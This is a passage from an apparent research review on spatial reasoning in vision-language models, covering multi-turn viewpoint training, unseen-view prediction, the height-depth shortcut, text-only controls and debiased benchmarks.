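Following a route requires a model to update its viewpoint several times. Su and colleagues created training data for this by linking questions about single turns that share a landmark or camera view. If *δ* is the clockwise angle of each turn, the heading after step *k* is

*h*ₖ = (*h*ₖ₋₁ + *δ*ₖ) mod 360°

For two right turns and then a left turn, *δ* is 90°, 90° and 270°, and the heading goes from 0° to 90°, then to 180°, and back to 90°. The training answers give each turn and, where available, the heading so far. Some of the angles come from changes in camera direction between two views, so the team needed no new human labels.

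They trained DK-VLM on 150,000 chains of two or three turns, alongside its other data. The test included longer chains than any in training:

| Turns in the chain | Whole chain correct, without chain training | With chain training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2% | 45.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 37.5% |
| 4 (none in training) | 0.0% | 20.6% |

A model that got each turn right 67% of the time would complete about 45% of two-turn chains and 20% of four-turn chains. The extra steps therefore roughly account for the lower score on four turns, which suggests the model had learned a rule it could repeat. Part of the improvement over the untrained version may come from practice with the question format.

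Chain training also helped on public tests. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 60.3% on route planning in VSI-Bench, and from 56.3% to 61.7% on ViewSpatial's questions from a person's perspective. The ViewSpatial result is better evidence of transfer because those questions do not ask for a sequence of turns. Overall VSI-Bench scores, however, changed by about a point or less.

### Predicting an unseen view

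A model can also be shown one of two paired views and trained to predict the other. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with BAGEL, a model that can generate images. In one task, the model sees a simulated room with a marked position and has to predict whether a chair would be on its left or right if the model moved there and turned. During training, it also learns to generate the true picture from that position. In the test, the chair stays on the same side in half the cases and changes sides in the other half, so repeating the answer from the original view is right only half the time.

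This training worked better than training on answers alone in several settings, even when the model answered without generating a picture. The benefit varied by task. For counting objects across several views, the gain was 3.4%, or about nine of the 260 test questions, which is within sampling error.

In *Render to Reason*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that spatial questions do little to make a model use geometry, because it can answer many of them from appearance and language patterns. Their model receives five video frames and the camera position of a withheld sixth frame. It has to predict which broad category, such as floor, wall or table, fills each cell of a 16-by-16 grid over the missing frame. Without the geometry features, the model predicted a layout that resembled the last frame it was given, so the task seems to require a change of viewpoint.

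Adding this task raised scores by up to 1.6 points on VSI-Bench and 2.2 on ReVSI, a version with corrected answers. But the frames were only 0.5 to 1.5 seconds apart, so many of the missing views were probably close to ones the model had seen. The training scenes were also indoor scans, like those in VSI-Bench, so the gains are weak evidence of improvement in unfamiliar kinds of places.

The model also received the missing frame's camera position directly, whereas an ordinary question describes the viewpoint in words. *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to estimate the camera position from such a description.

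There is less evidence about first- and third-person recordings and ordinary video. Matching first-person and outside views helped with mazes in the SenseNova experiments, and general video helped with navigation in Tong and colleagues' work. Neither result shows that such recordings teach a model to tell a person's left from the camera's left.

### Are labelled questions enough?

Some results favour labelled data for questions that require a change of viewpoint. Chain training added about 5 points on ViewSpatial's person-perspective questions, and the LeRF training added about 9 on one group of them. The gains from predicting missing views were smaller, but most VSI-Bench questions do not test perspective-taking, and the studies used different models. Bigverdi and colleagues compared the two methods more directly, and their results favour prediction in several settings. They also found that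 mixing examples with and without the target picture could help further, so the two methods may work best together.

*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) argues more broadly for prediction, on the grounds that people reason partly by picturing how a scene would change and current systems largely lack this ability. However, LeRF improved without generating new views, so a model doesn't need to draw the whole scene to answer questions about direction.

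A model may not need to learn to change viewpoint. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) uses separate programs to estimate the 3D scene and convert it to the requested frame, then gives the result to an ordinary vision-language model. It reports gains of about 10% on questions from other viewpoints without training. This approach depends on reconstructing the scene accurately. When Xiao and colleagues added a different external system, APC, to Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on questions from the viewpoint of a person or object fell from 47% to 28%.

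A model may also need to move around and act to learn perspective-taking properly. Leonard and Murray note that children begin to understand how a scene looks to someone else at about four and keep improving for years as they constantly move through the world. They suggest that this may explain why models trained on still pictures struggle. Yet their model improved greatly with labelled still pictures, so acting isn't necessary for simple left-right judgments. None of these studies compared learning by acting with learning from labels on the same scenes, so acting might still help with harder changes of viewpoint.

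## Do the gains reflect geometry or shortcuts?

A model can improve on spatial tests without learning geometry. It may learn that farther things usually appear higher in a photograph, or that the answer to most counting questions is "2". Shortcuts like these explain part of the gains from spatial training, and on some tests a large part. But many gains are too big for the known shortcuts to explain.

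### Why farther things look higher

Suppose a level camera stands at height *H* above a flat floor and has a focal length of *f* pixels. A point on the floor at distance *Z* then appears

*v* = *fH*/*Z*

pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 800 pixels and a camera height of 1.5 metres, a point 2 metres away is 600 pixels below the horizon, and a point 8 metres away is only 150 pixels below it. On a ceiling the rule reverses, because distant points approach the horizon from above. It can also fail for things on tables and shelves.

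Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, measured how often this rule holds in two benchmarks. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object is higher in 80.9% of the depth questions and lower in 10.7%. In the rest, the objects' vertical positions differ by less than 5% of the image height. In the depth questions of CV-Bench, the shares are 60.5% and 10.8%. Without the unclear cases, the rule gives the right order 88% of the time in EmbSpatial-Bench and 85% in CV-Bench.

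The team then fine-tuned three models on mixtures of 80,000 to 2 million samples drawn from five existing spatial datasets. The table shows accuracy before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all 2 million samples. Guessing gives 25% on EmbSpatial-Bench and 50% on CV-Bench.

| Model | EmbSpatial, fits the rule | EmbSpatial, breaks it | CV-Bench depth, fits the rule | CV-Bench depth, breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
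| Molmo-7B | 63.5 → 65.3 | 34.9 → 39.5 | 93.1 → 90.6 | 75.4 → 72.3 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 → 60.7 | 27.1 → 41.1 | 74.4 → 97.2 | 40.0 → 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 → 60.9 | 32.6 → 24.0 | 75.5 → 62.0 | 55.4 → 53.8 |

All three models did better on questions that followed the rule than on those that broke it, both before and after training. More data widened this gap for Qwen on EmbSpatial-Bench, from 22.1 to 36.9 points, but narrowed it for NVILA on CV-Bench, from 34.4 to 3.4. NVILA answered 26 of the 65 rule-breaking CV-Bench questions correctly before training and 61 afterwards.

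According to the paper's abstract, the bias "intensifies under data scaling even as overall benchmark accuracy improves". This is true of Qwen on EmbSpatial-Bench but not of the results as a whole. Of the six gaps in the table, one widened clearly, one barely changed and four narrowed, two of them by less than 3 points. The bias could also grow with a smaller amount of data and then shrink with more. NVILA's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench rose from 21.9 to 42.2 points with 80,000 samples, then fell to 19.6 with 2 million.

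A gap can also narrow when a model gets worse. Qwen's gap on CV-Bench fell from 20.1 to 8.2 points because its accuracy dropped on the questions that fit the rule. Its accuracy on all CV-Bench depth questions fell from 70.3% to 58.5%, while NVILA's rose from 69.2% to 93.8%. Qwen apparently learned little about depth from this training, which may be why it kept relying on height.

A model can have a small gap on one benchmark and a large one on another. RoboRefer, which shares NVILA's base model but was trained on more than 20 million samples, had a gap of 3.5 points on CV-Bench and 27.3 on EmbSpatial-Bench. The rule-breaking photographs may also be harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden objects.

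### Separating height from depth

To rule out such differences, Min and colleagues rendered scenes in a square corridor called SpatialTunnel. The camera looks straight down the middle, and objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. Two objects stay at fixed distances from the camera while each moves through 16 positions around the corridor, which changes their heights in the image but not the correct answer. Each of the 256 combinations of positions has 12 versions with different colours, shapes, sizes and lighting. Each image has four yes-or-no questions about which object is closer or farther. The correct answer is "yes" for two and "no" for the other two, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

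| Model | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, before → after training | 71.8 → 79.5 | 43.4 → 67.3 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, before → after training | 51.0 → 99.8 | 41.9 → 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before → after training | 65.3 → 68.1 | 34.2 → 33.5 |
| RoboRefer | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2, default | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 98.0 | 92.2 |
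| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 93.3 |

NVILA's result is good evidence that training can teach depth. The corridor looks nothing like an ordinary room, and the height rule can't explain 95.5% accuracy when it gives the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, although older than the current leading models, did slightly better when the rule failed.

These figures are based on final answers, whereas Min and colleagues mainly use the probability a model gives to the correct answer. By that measure, NVILA's gap widened from 3 to 13 points, but the original model was close to guessing, so it could not have shown much bias.

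The abstract's claim fits object size better. In another version of the corridor, the farther object grew while the nearer one shrank. After training, the difference in the probability of a correct answer between the two extremes rose from 6 to 25 points for Molmo and from 4 to 21 for NVILA. Yet both models also improved when size was misleading, Molmo from 55% to 64% and NVILA from 49% to 69%. Training apparently taught them something about depth but also made them rely more on size.

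### Directions inside the model

Min and colleagues also looked for the confusion in the models' internal vectors. They asked each question twice with the objects swapped ("Is A above or below B?" and "Is B above or below A?") and subtracted one internal vector from the other. The image and most of the words stay the same, so the difference should mainly reflect the relation. They averaged these differences to get one direction each for "above", "below", "far" and "close".

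Their entanglement index compares the pairs that perspective links with the pairs it opposes:

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

In these models, opposite relations have nearly opposite directions, so the index is close to the cosine of the angle between the directions for "above" and "far". A value of 0 means the two directions are perpendicular, and 0.5 means they are about 60 degrees apart.

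With 2 million samples, the index rose from 0.28 to 0.47 for Molmo and hardly changed for NVILA (0.54 to 0.55) or Qwen (0.46 to 0.47). The index predicted behaviour poorly. NVILA's index stayed high while the model became almost perfect in the corridor, and the original Molmo had the lowest index but a gap of more than 28 points on EmbSpatial-Bench.

A second measure, distance coherence, did better. It measures how consistently the "far" differences point in the same direction across images. When measured in the corridor, it correlated with accuracy on rule-breaking photographs, at 0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench. But coherence may partly measure accuracy, because a model that often misjudges which object is farther will produce differences in inconsistent directions.

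### When a useful cue becomes a problem

It makes sense for a model to use height, since height usually gives the right answer. Cui and colleagues found that on CV-Bench depth questions with a clear height difference, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the height rule 84.9% of the time, exactly as often as the correct answers do. They conclude that the model uses the cue but doesn't overuse it. The model still makes mistakes because it only partly recognises which pictures are exceptions to the rule.

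The model seems to get the cue from the image encoder's position codes. On a held-out half of the CV-Bench depth questions, mirroring the vertical codes changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the rule and 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Scrambling the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the result shows that the cue depends on intact vertical codes, but not that mirroring reverses it. The pattern did not recur on EmbSpatial-Bench.

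The training objective rewards this behaviour, but it also rewards learning depth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the height rule is right 85% of the time. Guessing gives an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and following the rule with 85% confidence lowers it to 0.42. Judging depth correctly would remove the remaining 0.42, a far larger reduction than contrastive training usually gives for learning "left". But height is easy to learn because the position codes already supply it.

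In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) show that a model can represent the correct depth order and still follow a misleading cue. They tested eleven models on rendered scenes and on photographs with depth-sensor measurements. In the rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.4% when height and size both agreed with depth, 42.8% when height was misleading, and 50.2% when size was misleading. On photographs, where conflicts are less extreme, it scored 89.2%, 75.0% and 77.5% in the same three conditions. SpaceThinker, the only spatially fine-tuned model they tested, still had the problem.

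A linear probe on the visual tokens of the two objects identified the nearer one in 99.0% of the rendered scenes where height was misleading. The researchers had trained the probe on scenes in which neither height nor size predicted depth, so it couldn't succeed by using those cues. On photographs where height was misleading, the same kind of probe was right 82.6% of the time, but only 40.3% when a plain grey image replaced the photograph.

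To test whether the model could use this information, the researchers strengthened it. Let *c*(A) and *c*(B) be the average vectors for objects A and B, and let *v* be the direction that separates nearer from farther. The sign of *v*·(*c*(A) − *c*(B)) indicates which object the model represents as nearer. Based on this sign, and without using the correct answer, they moved A's tokens a fixed distance along *v* and B's the opposite way, or the reverse if the sign was negative.

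Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% when height was misleading and from 50.2% to 90.8% when size was misleading. Random directions had almost no effect, and telling the model to ignore the cues lowered accuracy. The gains were much smaller on photographs, where accuracy with misleading height rose from 75.0% to 80.6%. On ordinary CV-Bench depth questions, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 93.5%. Some depth errors, like some left-right errors, therefore occur because the model doesn't make good use of the information it has encoded.

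A possible remedy is to train on spatial question sets with many more scenes where height and size are misleading, so that a model relying on those cues gets more answers wrong during training. Min and colleagues used existing datasets without balancing them this way, so their results don't show how well it would work.

### Answering without the picture

Other shortcuts are in the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for them by training a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the benchmarks without the images. They divided each benchmark into five parts, trained the model on the questions and answers from four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing.

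Its score rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, from 24.7 to 42.7, and by 13.1 on CV-Bench, from 47.3 to 60.3. On MMMU, whose academic questions don't come from templates, the score fell by 0.7. The templates make some answers easy to predict:

- More than half of the correct answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2".
- In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the nearer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase is in none of 42.
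- Sizes vary little within some kinds of object, such as dishwashers, so the name is often enough to estimate the size.

Models aren't normally trained on the test questions, but training data made from the same templates can contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other scenes, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7), so training increased the advantage of seeing the video by only 1.6 points.

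Cai and colleagues ran a closer control for their large spatial dataset, SenseNova-SI. They trained InternVL3-8B on 800,000 examples, a tenth of the dataset, and then repeated the training with the images removed. The last column divides the gain from text-only training by the gain from training with images.

| Test | Before training | Text-only training | Training with images | Text-only share of gain |
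|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 43% |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 38.5 | 42.4 | 53.8 | 25% |
| ViewSpatial | 38.6 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 40% |
| SITE | 41.1 | 42.5 | 47.7 | 21% |
| MindCube-Tiny | 41.5 | 44.2 | 56.9 | 18% |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 2% |

Text-only training helped least on the hand-written questions of MMSI-Bench. The 8.4-point gain there is smaller than the gain on VSI-Bench, but text-only training reproduced almost none of it. On ViewSpatial, a test of perspective-taking, text-only training reproduced two-fifths of the gain.

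These shares are only a rough guide, because a model that can see the images may learn different things from the same questions. Some of what a model learns from text is also real spatial knowledge, such as the usual sizes of objects, which it needs to judge distances in metres. But knowing that "2" is the most common answer is a shortcut, because it gives the model no information about the room.

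The clearest failure was a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on MindCube's own training questions. Cai and colleagues found that it scored 51.7% with the images and 50.7% without them. The InternVL3-8B model trained on the full SenseNova dataset also did better than chance without images, at 52.5%, but it scored 85.6% with them. At least 33 points of its score therefore depended on the images.

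### Gains that survive debiasing

If shortcuts explained all the gains, the gains should disappear on a benchmark without shortcuts. Brown, Yang and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. They used hand-written filters to find questions with predictable answers, such as those about objects close to the average size for their kind. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. The advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average.

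Spatial training still produces large gains on the debiased version of the benchmark. The full SenseNova training raised InternVL3-8B's score by about 27 points on the original and 24 on the debiased version. In SIMS-V, Brown and colleagues trained two models on 25,000 questions about simulated homes. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 8.4 points on the original and 7.7 on the debiased version, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 5.4 on both.

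These averages hide some losses. LLaVA-OneVision's gain on absolute distance shrank from 16.4 to 5.8 points. Much of its apparent skill at measuring may therefore have come from predictable answers. The most stable gain was in identifying the order in which objects appear, on which LLaVA-Video improved by about 26 points in both versions. This task requires watching the video, but it tests memory for events at least as much as geometry.

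The debiased benchmark also has limits. Without seeing the video, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video still scored 32.0 on it, 11.7 points higher than the original model's 20.3. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty relative-direction questions but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

### What a claim of spatial learning should pass

A text-only control should include training on the text. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), a benchmark whose designers chose questions that need the image. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. *Lost on Campus* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning and navigation, reports that Qwen3.5-27B without images did about as well as guessing or always choosing the most common answer. This check is useful, but it could miss subtler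 patterns that a model would learn in training, such as books usually being nearer.

Researchers should also test the trained model without images and change the order and format of the answers. When Cai and colleagues required a correct answer under every rotation of the answer options, the MindCube-trained model's score fell from 51.7% to 23.1%, while the SenseNova model's fell only from 85.6% to 75.6%. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, Liao et al. (2026) compared multiple-choice with open-ended answers and also removed the images. They found that a model could appear to improve greatly at block counting without counting the blocks in the picture.

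None of these text controls can detect the height shortcut, because a model needs the image to use it. Claims about depth therefore need separate scores for questions where height and size suggest the correct depth order and questions where they don't. CV-Bench has only 65 questions of the second kind, too few to show small improvements. A further control model should be trained on the same number of non-spatial questions, to separate spatial learning from practice with the answer format.
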